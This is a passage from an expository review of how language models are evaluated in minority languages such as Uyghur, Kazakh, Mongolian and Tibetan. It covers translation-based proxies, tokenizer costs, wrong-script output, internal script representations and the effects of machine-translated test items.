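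The last row shows a small model that the group trained further on raw text in each language (continued pretraining). Its average is almost identical to the 7B model's, but the 7B model is slightly better at multiple choice and English output, while the small one is much better at writing the minority languages. It even writes them better than the 14B model, which is more than nine times its size. The 14B model is the better choice for sorting Uyghur news by topic, but the small one might be better for writing Uyghur headlines.

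The group also developed TriMix, a method that combines such models while they are running. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. TriMix adds up the scores from a large model trained to follow instructions and a small model trained further on the language, and adjusts for what the small model knew before that training. The group tested a combination of a 1.5B and a 7B model on Kazakh, removing one ingredient at a time. The full combination scored 38.1. The score fell by 7.6 points without what the small model had learned from Kazakh text, by 4.2 without the benefit of the larger size, and by 0.9 without the instruction training. Knowledge of the language mattered more than size in this experiment, but the exact proportions may not hold for other combinations or languages.

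### The case for translation as a proxy

In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about using a single task. They tested 14 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's scores for translating from English into many languages with its scores in the same languages on nine other benchmarks, including tests of reading, mathematics and general knowledge.

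They measured the relationship with Pearson's *r*, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when the sets have no linear relationship. For Phi-4, a 14B model that they present as typical, the median *r* across benchmarks and translation datasets was 0.91 with translations scored by xCOMET, a program trained to imitate human ratings. On Belebele's reading questions, *r* was 0.94 across 115 languages when another such program scored the translations.

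Those results are consistent with the Qwen-2.5 runs, because a correlation doesn't measure how steeply one score rises with the other. If a model scores 10, 20 and 30 for translation in three languages and 40, 60 and 80 for topics, *r* is exactly 1, though its topic scores rise twice as fast. Translation scores can therefore predict which languages a model handles badly without showing how badly it handles them or how good it is at a given skill.

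The two groups also compared different things. Issaka and colleagues compared languages within one model. Their result can help someone who has a model decide which of a hundred languages need closer testing. They recommend translation for this first screening, followed by tests of particular tasks. Someone choosing between models for Kazakh instead needs to know whether the model that is best at translation is also best at reading comprehension.

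MiLiC-Eval's published scores offer some evidence on whether models that read a language well also translate into it well. A rank correlation compares the order of models on two tasks and is 1 when the order is identical. This comparison excludes EMMA-500 and BayLing-2 because their scores are swapped between the paper's summary and its detailed tables. Across the other thirteen models, the rank correlation between reading Uyghur and translating the encyclopaedic sentences into Uyghur is 0.97. For the same tasks in Kazakh, it is only 0.45. For example, GPT-4o-mini came fourth in Kazakh reading but near the bottom in translation into Kazakh, with a chrF++ score of 1.3, because it tends to write Kazakh in Cyrillic.

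Translation into English tracks reading comprehension much more closely than translation out of English does. The rank correlation between Kazakh reading scores and Kazakh-to-English translation scores is 0.92. These figures are rough because they cover only thirteen models, and the wide range of model ability makes high correlations easier to get. Still, they suggest that translation into English is the safer proxy for comprehension when a language has two scripts. Issaka and colleagues tested only translation out of English.

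High rank correlations can also hide differences on individual tasks between models that are close together. Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4o-mini have nearly the same Uyghur average and rank next to each other in both reading and translation. But GPT-4o-mini got 92.4% of the vocabulary questions right, compared with 86.4% for Gemma-3-12B, while Gemma-3-12B led by 7 points on sentence topics and by 8 on headlines.

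The highest correlations may be unreliable for two reasons. Some are based on as few as three languages, and a high *r* can easily arise by chance in such a small sample. Also, two of the nine benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, were translated by machine. Machine translation is usually worse in languages with little text, so the questions may be harder to understand in the same languages that the models translate badly. That would raise the correlation even if the models reasoned equally well in every language.

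The scoring programs could have a similar effect. xCOMET was trained on human ratings in far fewer languages than the models were tested in. If it gives unfairly low scores in languages that are rare in its training data, those scores will coincide with low benchmark results for reasons unrelated to translation quality. BLEU isn't trained on ratings and still had a median *r* of 0.79, so this can't be the whole explanation.

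With chrF++, the measure MiLiC-Eval uses, the median *r* was only 0.63. This may be partly because the correlation depends on comparing scores across target languages, which is hard to do with chrF++. The correlation was also weaker for some kinds of test, with a median of 0.72 for mathematics and 0.62 for INCLUDE, a benchmark that emphasises regional knowledge. Translation scores seem a reasonable way to find languages where a model is likely to fail, but they are much less reliable for finding out whether it can solve a mathematics problem or answer a question about local life.

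### The same question by way of English

When a model gives a wrong answer in Kazakh, it may have misunderstood the question, reasoned badly, or failed to express a correct answer. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) tried to separate reasoning errors from the other two kinds by asking the same questions in two ways. People wrote each of the benchmark's 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. There are ten questions in each of five categories: general facts, reasoning, technical knowledge, Kazakh culture and Mongolian culture.

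In the direct condition, the model got the question in Kazakh or Mongolian and answered in that language. In the other, it had to translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Eight models answered all 50 questions in English and under both conditions in Kazakh and Mongolian, giving 2,000 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them using an answer sheet, with up to two points each for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

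The models averaged 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian when they answered directly. Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, accounts for most of the gap between English and the other two. It scored 82.3% in English, 15.7% in Kazakh, where it often wrote Kyrgyz instead, and 4.7% in Mongolian. Without it, the gap shrinks from 13.8 to about 6.3 points for Kazakh and from 16.7 to about 8.0 points for Mongolian.

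The detour through English made little difference overall, but its effect varied between groups of models.

| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, via English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, via English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
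| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, reasoning in English closed about a sixth of the gap in Kazakh and just over a quarter in Mongolian, which suggests that poor reasoning in those languages didn't cause most of it. The rest presumably comes from understanding the question and writing the answer, which the models still had to do in Kazakh or Mongolian. A lack of cultural knowledge can't explain it, since the English questions covered the same cultures.

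The gains for Qwen3 and DeepSeek may partly be chance. Each condition has 100 answers from these two models, worth up to 600 points, so the gain in Mongolian is about 26 points and the gain in Kazakh about 13. A few questions could account for much of that. The slight losses among the first five models are smaller still. Beibitkhan suggests that those models already reason in something close to English internally, so telling them to do so adds nothing. That would fit the results, but the experiment didn't measure what happens inside the models.

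A cleaner test of reading would give the model a good human translation of the question and have it answer in English. MiLiC-Eval's mathematics task comes close, because models can reason in English and need to write almost nothing in the minority language. Llama-3.1-8B solved 75.0% of the problems in English but only 48.0% in Uyghur and 8.7% in Mongolian. Reading the question is therefore a large part of the difficulty for small models. Gemini-2.0-Flash solved between 78.5% and 86.0% in all four minority languages, including 85.5% in Mongolian, so the difficulty is not inherent in the languages.

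*Left Behind* also graded fluency separately from accuracy. In Mongolian, the eight models averaged 87.5% for fluency and 62.7% for accuracy. Aya Expanse accounts for nearly all of the lost fluency. Its total score was so low that its fluency can't have been above about 14%, so the other seven models must have averaged at least 98%. Their accuracy was only about 70%. Accuracy averaged just 78.5% in English, so many of the errors have nothing to do with Mongolian. The fluency grades also depend on how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the language. But if those grades are roughly right, a Mongolian reader would get almost no hint from the wording that an answer was wrong.

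## Experiments on writing systems and tokenizers

Zhang and colleagues used the tokenizers of four model families to count the tokens in an average sentence from MiLiC-Eval's encyclopaedic texts. The sentence took about 27 tokens in English and 31 in Chinese. Tibetan and traditional Mongolian needed by far the most, between about 100 and 430. With GPT-4.1's tokenizer, the sentence took 432 tokens in traditional Mongolian script and about 54, an eighth as many, in Cyrillic Mongolian.

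Models also do worst in Mongolian. The script may be the reason, but they were also trained on very little text in that script, and they would probably do badly in any language with so little training text, whatever its script.

### Why one letter can take three tokens

Developers build a tokenizer's list of pieces before they train the model. As Silfverström explains in *The Nordic token tax* (2026), they start with the smallest units and find the two pieces that most often appear next to each other in a large body of text. They add that pair to the list as a new piece, then repeat this until the list is full. GPT-6.1's list has about 200,000 entries. It includes the English word "meeting" but not the Swedish *mötet* ("the meeting"), so the tokenizer splits *mötet* into *mö* and *tet*.

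A script that hardly occurs in that body of text gets almost no entries, so its letters remain split into bytes. Each Mongolian letter takes three bytes, so the word *nom* ("book") can take nine tokens. Nearly all the letters share their first two bytes and differ only in the third. At three tokens per letter, 432 tokens would make 144 letters, a plausible length for one of these sentences. GPT-4.1's list therefore probably has almost no Mongolian pieces longer than a letter.

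Byte counts explain only a small part of the difference in token counts between the two Mongolian scripts. A tokenizer that split everything into bytes would need about one and a half times as many tokens for the traditional script as for Cyrillic, or slightly more because traditional spelling tends to be longer, but the actual ratio is eight. Most of the difference must come from longer Cyrillic pieces in the tokenizer's vocabulary, many of which are probably there because they are common in Russian.

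Other small languages benefit from related languages in the same way. CLEAR, a research coalition on language fairness in AI, counted tokens in 200 languages, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026). In one model, the most expensive language needed 17 times as many tokens as the cheapest. Among the 20 languages most used online, the ratio was between 1.5 and 5. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, has no section in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, but it did well because it uses Latin letters and resembles Italian and other Romance languages that the collection covers.

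Silfverström sent 3,000 sentences to twelve recent models and found that Swedish cost 32% to 68% more than English, and Finnish up to twice as much. Traditional Mongolian is an extreme case, with 16 times as many tokens as English.

A larger vocabulary doesn't automatically help. A University of New Mexico tutorial puts GPT-4's vocabulary at 100,277 tokens and its successor at 200,019. GPT-4.1 already uses the larger one. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, 2025) found that enlarging the vocabulary alone didn't reduce the differences between languages, probably because the new entries also go to whatever is frequent in the training text. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language did reduce them, as did allowing tokens to span the space between two words.

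### What the extra tokens cost

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. At $2 per million tokens, a million of the encyclopaedic sentences would cost $54 to process in English and $864 in traditional Mongolian. Models also write one token at a time, so an answer in traditional Mongolian takes about sixteen times as many steps as one in English.

Extra tokens also use up the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens has room for about 4,700 of the English sentences but fewer than 300 of the Mongolian ones. An investor quoted by IT之家 gives the example of an AI tutor, which needs to remember a pupil's earlier mistakes and will run out of room sooner in some languages than in others. In the same article, the head of an Indian AI company expects the difference in cost to matter less over time because token prices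 are falling fast, but lower prices don't enlarge the context window.

Training also becomes more expensive. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues estimate in *The Token Tax* that doubling the number of tokens quadruples training cost and time. That is probably too high for most training runs. A model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and this part of the work grows with the square of the number of tokens, but much of the rest grows only in proportion to it.

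Long token sequences may have caused some of the zeros in MiLiC-Eval. In the detailed Mongolian results, EMMA-500-7B scored near chance on vocabulary (25.4%) and slightly above chance on sentence topics (21.1%). But on the tasks with the longest prompts, it scored only 1% on passage topics and zero on reading comprehension, response selection and headlines.

EMMA-500-7B builds on Llama 2, which has a context window of 4,096 tokens. Judging roughly by GPT-4.1's token counts, five solved translation examples and a test sentence would fit, at about 2,700 tokens, but five dialogues with their questions and answers could easily be too long. The paper's summary table lists these results under BayLing-2 instead, but they are much more consistent with a model that has a short window. If the prompts were too long, the zeros don't measure the model's ability in Mongolian.

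### Whether more tokens mean lower scores

Lundin and colleagues tested ten models on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in 16 African languages. For every model and in all five subjects, accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens per word. This is only a correlation, and a shortage of text could produce it even if the tokenizer had no effect on accuracy. If a language is rare in the training data, its words get few entries on the token list and are split into more tokens, and the model also has less text to learn from.

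Google's two models in MiLiC-Eval allow a better comparison because Gemma-3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini-2.0. Gemma-3-12B averaged 25.1 in Mongolian, while Gemini-2.0-Flash averaged 66.8. The tokenizer can't explain that gap, which is more likely due to differences in size and training text. Gemini's score also shows that a model can learn to read the script well even when it takes several times as many tokens as English.

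For a small model, the tokenizer seems to matter more. Zhang and colleagues took Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in its series, and continued its pretraining on their MC2 corpus, once in Uyghur and once in Mongolian. They chose these languages because the model scored highest in Uyghur and lowest in Mongolian. To keep the model from losing its English, they added English text equal to 20% of the size of each corpus. They trained for one pass through the text and ran MiLiC-Eval at intervals to see which skills improved.

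In Uyghur, all the skills improved. Lexicology and topic modelling gained most, while syntax, generation, translation and symbolic reasoning gained little. Mongolian scores hardly changed. The tokenizer was splitting most Mongolian letters into bytes, so the group added 3,000 tokens from the Mongolian corpus and repeated the training. Some scores fell at first, perhaps because the model had to adjust to the new tokens. Lexicology and topic modelling scores then rose noticeably, much as they had in Uyghur.

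The two Mongolian runs are the paper's best evidence that a tokenizer can limit a model's performance, because both used the same text, script and original model. The second run did not have the advantage of more training either. Each update used about half a million tokens, and the new tokenizer encoded the corpus in fewer tokens, so the model would have had fewer updates.

A shortage of new text doesn't explain the poor result of the first Mongolian run either, because MC2 has very roughly 320 million letters of Mongolian and 370 million of Uyghur. But the model had already seen some Uyghur in its original training, and much less Mongolian.

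Zhang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to earlier research, which had found that adding tokens made little difference to test scores. Both findings may be right if added tokens help mainly when the tokenizer would otherwise fall back on bytes. The new result also comes from one very small model, and a larger one may need less help combining bytes into letters.

The small gains in generation and translation should be interpreted with similar caution. Zhang and colleagues take them to suggest that continued pretraining may be a poor way to teach a model to write a language. But in later experiments with TriMix, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training wrote the minority languages better than an ordinary 14-billion-parameter one. The gains may instead be small because a model with half a billion parameters is too small to write well in a new language.

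### Right language, wrong script

GPT-4o-mini switched to Cyrillic in 95% of the headlines it wrote for Kazakh news articles in Arabic script, and in 36% of those it wrote for articles in traditional Mongolian. It scored 40.0 chrF++ when translating the encyclopaedic sentences from Kazakh into English, but only 1.3 from English into Kazakh.

The 1.3 follows almost entirely from the way chrF++ averages eight comparisons: one for each length of run from one to six characters, one for single words and one for word pairs. Suppose the reference is a sentence of 14 words and 100 letters in Arabic script, followed by a full stop, and the model writes exactly the same sentence in Cyrillic. Only the full stop matches. It is one of 101 characters and, because chrF++ also treats punctuation marks as words, one of 15 words. Those two comparisons give 1.0% and 6.7%, and the other six give zero:

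chrF++ = (1.0 + 6.7 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 8 ≈ 1.0

A flawless translation in the wrong script would score about 1, plus a little for any numbers or names in Latin letters, so GPT-4o-mini's score of 1.3 is almost no evidence of how good its Kazakh is.

The table gives chrF++ for the encyclopaedic sentences and ROUGE-L for the headlines. Scores this low are a sign of the wrong script, because even poor Kazakh in Arabic letters shares some letters with the reference. Ministral-8B, one of the weakest models in the study, scored 5.3.

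| Model | Kazakh to English | English to Kazakh | English to Uyghur | Kazakh headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.0 | 1.3 | 28.3 | 6.0 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 30.4 | 1.3 | 9.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.6 | 1.0 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 20.4 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.9 | 15.4 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.0 | 36.3 | 48.7 | 33.9 |

Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B very likely translated into Cyrillic too. But their headline scores are too high for output in Cyrillic, so they must have written many of the headlines in Arabic script. A headline prompt includes the whole article in Arabic script, and a model can copy words from it, whereas the sentence to be translated is in English. How often a model switches scripts on one task is therefore a poor guide to how often it does so on another.

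GPT-4.1 shows a similar contrast in Mongolian. It scored 0.6 when translating the encyclopaedic sentences from English and 7.2 on the dialogues. Nearly all of its encyclopaedic translations were probably in the wrong script, but many of its dialogue translations were not.

Wrong-script output lowers GPT-4o-mini's Kazakh average only moderately. If the model had scored as well at writing Kazakh as it did at writing Uyghur, its Kazakh average would have been about 53 instead of 48.9. Its Uyghur average is 63.6, so most of the gap between the two languages has other causes. Wrong-script output lowers its syntax score much more, because that score depends on headlines and translation.

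Transliterating the output before scoring would separate using the wrong script from writing the language badly. A researcher would report the percentage of answers in the right script and the chrF++ score after converting all the answers to that script. If GPT-4o-mini's Kazakh scored 25 after conversion, its main problem would be the choice of script, whereas a score of 5 would mean it was also bad at writing Kazakh.

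Converting Mongolian answers would require help from native speakers. A researcher could avoid converting them by scoring Cyrillic answers against the original Cyrillic sentences, but Zhang and colleagues report only the scores against references in the scripts used in China.

Both scores would be useful, but to different people. A reader in Xinjiang who doesn't know Cyrillic can't use a Cyrillic headline, however good it is, so a score near zero is fair for that reader. A developer who can add a script converter to an app needs to know how good the Kazakh is after conversion.

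### The same message in two scripts

Researchers can test how much the script affects a model's comprehension by giving it the same sentences in two scripts. MiLiC-Eval's sentence-topic test would make this easy for Mongolian, since the sentences and their labels exist in both Cyrillic and the traditional script. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens in both scripts but ran the tasks only in the traditional one. GPT-4.1 named the right topic for 21.1% of the traditional-script sentences, not far above the 16.2% expected from guessing. If it did well on the Cyrillic versions, the problem would be its grasp of the traditional script and not of Mongolian.

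*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai et al., 2025) makes this kind of comparison for Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. People write these languages in their own scripts but also, especially in chat messages, in Latin letters. The test data are 3,153 WhatsApp messages, some in English, that pregnant women, mothers and carers sent to a health organisation in India. Models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. More than 80% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters, so a test of Hindi in its own script would miss most of what these users write.

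The models were scored by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label and gives common labels more weight. F1 combines precision (the share of messages given a label that belong to it) with recall (the share of messages belonging to a label that were given it). The five best models scored 1 to 8 points lower on average for messages in Latin letters than for messages in the languages' own scripts. In Nepali, the gap reached 24 points for some models.

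Different people had written the two sets of messages, however, and those who used Latin letters may have written more hastily or asked about different things. The group therefore took 453 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which doctors had already judged how urgent each case was. GPT-4o translated every prompt into all six languages, in their own scripts and in Latin letters. Five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the Latin-letter versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 3 points lower.

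Khullar and colleagues conclude that the way the messages are written causes the gap, since both versions had the same medical content. That is probably right, but GPT-4o produced both versions. If it writes romanized Telugu less well than Telugu in its own script, part of the gap comes from lower-quality messages.

Another experiment avoids this problem by starting with the real messages. GPT-4o rewrote the romanized ones in the languages' own scripts or translated them into English, and the models labelled them again.

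| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Own script, as sent | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Latin letters, as sent | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Latin letters, rewritten in own script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Latin letters, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |

GPT-4o gained 4.2 points from a conversion it had done itself, so it could evidently interpret the messages but didn't make full use of that ability when labelling them directly. Qwen3-80B gained 7.5 points, but this gain is harder to interpret because another model had done the conversion, and with it some of the interpretation. The conversion probably also standardized spellings such as *krna* for *karna* ("to do"), which appears in one Hindi message.

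Most of the extra errors came from models calling clear messages vague. The four best models did this with 12.8% of the non-urgent messages in the languages' own scripts and 25.2% of those in Latin letters. They caught almost the same share of emergencies in both, at 66.8% and 65.4%. So Latin letters mainly made these models less useful for routine questions.

In these results, the text a model was trained on in a particular language and script seems to matter more than whether the alphabet is common. The models did worse with Latin letters, which tokenizers handle best, than with the scripts of India. Their training data probably included more carefully written text in the Indian scripts, and romanized Hindi has no fixed spelling. If training text does matter more, Kazakhstan's planned switch to a Latin alphabet could make models worse at Kazakh at first, even if the new alphabet needs fewer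 tokens.

### How models represent scripts internally

Two groups studied whether models internally represent a language written in two scripts as one language or two. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched for units that are active mainly for one language, where a unit is either a single neuron or a pattern of activity extracted by a separate program. They ran the same FLORES sentences through the models in each language's usual script and in Latin letters, then compared the two sets of units.

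The overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If each set had 100 units and 40 were in both, the overlap would be 40/160, or 0.25. The measured overlap was usually below 0.3. Overlap with the English units was close to zero, so the models weren't treating the romanized text as English either. Even removing the accent marks from the Latin letters changed most of the units. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, with an overlap often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. These units apparently respond to letters and words more than to grammar.

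The method has a built-in bias, though, because it selects units that respond to only one or a few languages, and letters are among the easiest ways to distinguish languages. A unit that responded to the idea of a tiger in Hindi, English and Chinese would not qualify. The low overlap therefore doesn't mean a model processes the two versions separately throughout. Verma and colleagues also report that larger models can understand romanized text well and still have separate units for it.

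Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found that models keep the choice of script partly separate from the content. They first used the logit lens, a technique that shows which token a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. When Llama-3.1-8B converted Malayalam words into Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic or Greek letters, pieces of the word in Latin letters sometimes appeared in the upper layers before the final script did. This task consists only of converting letters, and earlier work had found such Latin pieces less often in translation and other tasks.

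The group then tried to change the script directly. They recorded the model's internal activity on 900 pairs of sentences, each pair containing the same sentence in its usual script and in Latin letters. They averaged the difference between the two versions to get a direction from one script to the other. Adding a small amount of that difference while the model was writing usually switched the script of the output and mostly kept its meaning. For instance, the model answered a Hindi question about managing time with a sensible list of tips in Hindi, written in Latin letters.

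A direction based only on Hindi and Arabic also switched Russian, Greek, Thai and other languages to Latin letters in most cases. The reverse was less predictable, with Polish sometimes coming out in Cyrillic, Indonesian in Thai script and French in Arabic script.

A few components near the end of the model strongly influence which script it writes in. Gurgurov and colleagues copied the activity of five attention heads, which pass information between tokens, from a run with Hindi in Devanagari into a run with Hindi in Latin letters. The output switched to Devanagari every time when they did this at every step, and in 36% of cases when they did it only for the first token. They found no similarly small set of heads for switching to Latin letters.

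If the same separation exists for Kazakh, GPT-4o-mini may process the language reasonably well and fail only in choosing the script. Its score of 40.0 for translation into English is consistent with that. But Gurgurov and colleagues only switched between Latin and other scripts, while Kazakh requires a switch from Cyrillic to Arabic. Steering a model away from Cyrillic might not produce the right alphabet. The FLORES sentences in both Kazakh scripts could provide the steering direction for an open model such as Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 1.0 for translation into Kazakh. If the switch worked and that score rose to the level of the model's Uyghur score, the choice of script would have been most of the problem.

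## Experiments comparing translated and native test items

Six of MiLiC-Eval's nine tasks use text that people translated from Chinese or English. Translating a test is easier than writing a new one, and it produces the same questions in every language. Machine translation could make this even easier if it is good enough to replace human translation. But even a flawless translation may not test the same things as native questions, because an American science exam translated into Tibetan still covers what American pupils learn.

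### Replacing the translators with software

Zhang and colleagues measured how machine translation affects scores. They used NLLB-200-3.3B, a translation model that covers about 200 languages, to translate the reading, response-selection and mathematics questions from Chinese into Tibetan, Uyghur and Kazakh. They left out Mongolian because NLLB can't produce the traditional script. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on both versions.

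| Language and task | Human translation | Machine translation | Fall | Fall after correction for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan, reading | 50.4 | 40.0 | 21% | 44% |
| Tibetan, response selection | 43.3 | 36.9 | 15% | 35% |
| Tibetan, mathematics | 25.2 | 11.9 | 52% | 52% |
| Uyghur, reading | 58.2 | 41.8 | 28% | 53% |
| Uyghur, response selection | 51.1 | 42.2 | 17% | 34% |
| Uyghur, mathematics | 44.3 | 31.3 | 29% | 29% |
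| Kazakh, reading | 49.7 | 40.3 | 19% | 41% |
| Kazakh, response selection | 38.7 | 32.3 | 16% | 47% |
| Kazakh, mathematics | 24.9 | 19.3 | 22% | 22% |

The paper gives the fall in Uyghur reading as 19%, but its detailed scores imply 28%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that mathematics suffers most because it needs the most accurate translation, but the scores give little reason to think that mathematics is especially sensitive. In Tibetan, the raw scores were 52% lower in mathematics and 21% lower in reading on the machine translations than on the human ones, but the reading scores include the 27% that guessing would give. Measured above chance, the reading score fell from 50.4 − 27 = 23.4 points to 40.0 − 27 = 13.0 points, a loss of 44%. Most of the difference between the two tasks therefore comes from guessing. In Uyghur and Kazakh, reading lost a larger share than mathematics. These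 percentages are rough because each test has only 200 questions.

The most common error was repetition, where NLLB wrote the same words over and over. In mathematics problems it also often dropped or changed numbers. If "12 apples" becomes "15 apples", a model that solves the translated problem correctly will be marked wrong, because the answer key hasn't changed. Part of the fall in scores therefore comes from mistranslated questions. Tibetan speakers could measure this part by solving the machine-translated problems.

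Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, used the same version of NLLB but reached the opposite conclusion, that machine translation is an acceptable substitute for human translation. They translated four tests into as many as 198 languages. In each test, the model chooses between two or three answers. Where human translations already existed, accuracy on the human and machine translations differed by only 2.6% on average.

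The kind of test probably explains much of the disagreement. Most of the human translations were in widely spoken languages such as Chinese, Russian and French. The items were only one or a few sentences long, and a wrong word in a short story often doesn't change which ending is more plausible.

Some individual scores also changed by more than the small average, in both directions. On XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect where guessing gives 50%, XLM-R fell from 66% to 58% in Swahili but rose from 49% to 59% in Quechua when machine translation replaced human translation. On a test of story endings in ten languages, XLM-R's average hardly changed, but Aya-101, the strongest of the three models in that test, fell from 92.1% to 87.4%. Current models are much stronger than Aya-101, so the 2.6% figure may well understate how much bad translations would lower their scores.

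The same translations also showed that published tests can overestimate how well models handle low-resource languages, because the tests include only a few such languages and models tend to handle those better than the rest. On XCOPA, the model BLOOMz averaged 63.0% in the low-resource languages of the original test but 54.3% across a much wider set. After correction for guessing, these scores are 26% and 9%. Both sets of questions were machine-translated, so the translation method can't by itself explain the gap, though NLLB may translate the languages missing from the original test worse. The pattern was less consistent for Aya-101, which did worse in the wider set on only one of its three tests. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) is a later published version of this work.

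Machine translation affected scores more in a test with open answers. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared Google Translate with human translators on short factual questions in 31 languages. All eleven models scored lower on the machine translations, by between 2% and 34%. A reply counts as correct only if it matches a listed answer exactly, so a badly translated answer key can cause a right reply to be marked wrong. The ranking of the models hardly changed (correlation 0.97), but some languages looked up to 12 points easier or harder. In this test, machine translation was good enough for choosing a model but not for deciding which languages needed more work.

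### Whether better translators have solved the problem

The NLLB family dates from 2022, and newer models translate better. NLLB's translations into Tibetan scored 23.0 in chrF++, while Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 33 to 34 on MiLiC-Eval's translation tasks. These scores are only loosely comparable, because Gemini translated from English and partly from different texts. Still, the exact losses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are probably out of date, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 model.

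The most encouraging results come from *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to translate twelve English tests into 60 other languages. GPT-4o also translated every item back into English and graded how well the meaning was preserved. It redid items with low grades, and the researchers removed the worst that remained. People then rated how well the meaning was preserved in 100 of the translated questions in each of nine languages, and in human translations of the same questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o averaged 4.71 and the human translators 4.74. GPT-4o matched or beat the human translators in eight languages but scored lower in Chinese, at 3.85 against 4.31.

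However, all nine are large languages such as Spanish, Japanese and Indonesian. The raters also judged only the quality of the translations, and nobody compared models' scores on the two versions. So the result suggests that machine translation is safe for Spanish but provides little evidence about Tibetan.

For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues sampled items from twelve Icelandic tests. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed. They judged that none of the 250 items from a machine-translated HellaSwag were valid, and fewer than 10% of the 28 from a machine-translated MMLU. They found no severely flawed items in the sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland.

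Two Icelandic versions of ARC, an American school science test, show that translation quality doesn't depend only on the choice of translator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both, but 55% of the items were valid in one and only 20% in the other. One question in the worse version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times, the same kind of error that NLLB made. The better version also has errors, such as replacing foreign surnames with Icelandic ones. A question about the treatment of milk credits the discovery to "Louis Guðmundsson" instead of Louis Pasteur.

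Automatic checks can miss errors that a speaker of the language would see at once. The Icelandic version of Belebele, supposedly translated by people, lists *kalkúnn* among several countries. *Kalkúnn* means turkey the bird, while Turkey the country is *Tyrkland*. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that a translator used software. Translating the item back into English, as Han and colleagues did, would probably not reveal the mistake, because *kalkúnn* comes back as "turkey".

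The Icelandic figures also have weaknesses. The three reviewers knew which tests were machine-translated, and on some tests they often disagreed about how serious a flaw was. The review didn't measure how the flaws affected model scores, and a model can often answer a badly worded question. But in some of these tests so few items were valid that stricter or more lenient reviewers would hardly change the conclusion.

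For Tibetan or Uyghur, the practical approach is to use the best available translator and have a native speaker check a random sample of items. If the speaker finds no serious errors in 100 items, probably fewer than 3% of the items in the whole test have one. Without that check, a developer who doesn't read the language can't tell whether a low score comes from the model or from errors in the translated questions.

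### What translation does to the language

Even careful human translators leave traces of the original. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (Keinan and Tsarfaty, 2026) explains that translated text tends to be simpler and more literal than native text, and closer to the source language in structure. In Kazakh, for instance, "in my house" is *üyimde*, where *-im* expresses "my". A translator who follows the English or Chinese wording may write *meniñ üyimde*, with a separate word for "my". The phrase is correct, but a writer who wasn't translating would often leave out *meniñ*.

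A test full of such sentences may be too easy. It has fewer of the compact word forms that are hard for a model trained mostly on English, and its word order may also be closer to English. Keinan and Tsarfaty cite a 2023 study by Hele-Andra Kuulmets and Mark Fishel, in which scores on a translated Estonian question-answering test overestimated how well models did on native questions. Choenni and colleagues suspect the same effect where machine translation raised their scores.

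Unnatural wording can also make a question harder to understand, and translation errors usually lower scores. Researchers therefore cannot correct for translationese by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. A score on translated items might be too high for one model and too low for another.

### When translated scores predict native ones

A translated test can still be useful if it leads to the same conclusions as a native one. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) call this proxy validity in *Gold vs. Translation*. They ran 29 models on seven pairings of translated and native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The translated tests were versions of MMLU, a large English multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, from the translation service DeepL.

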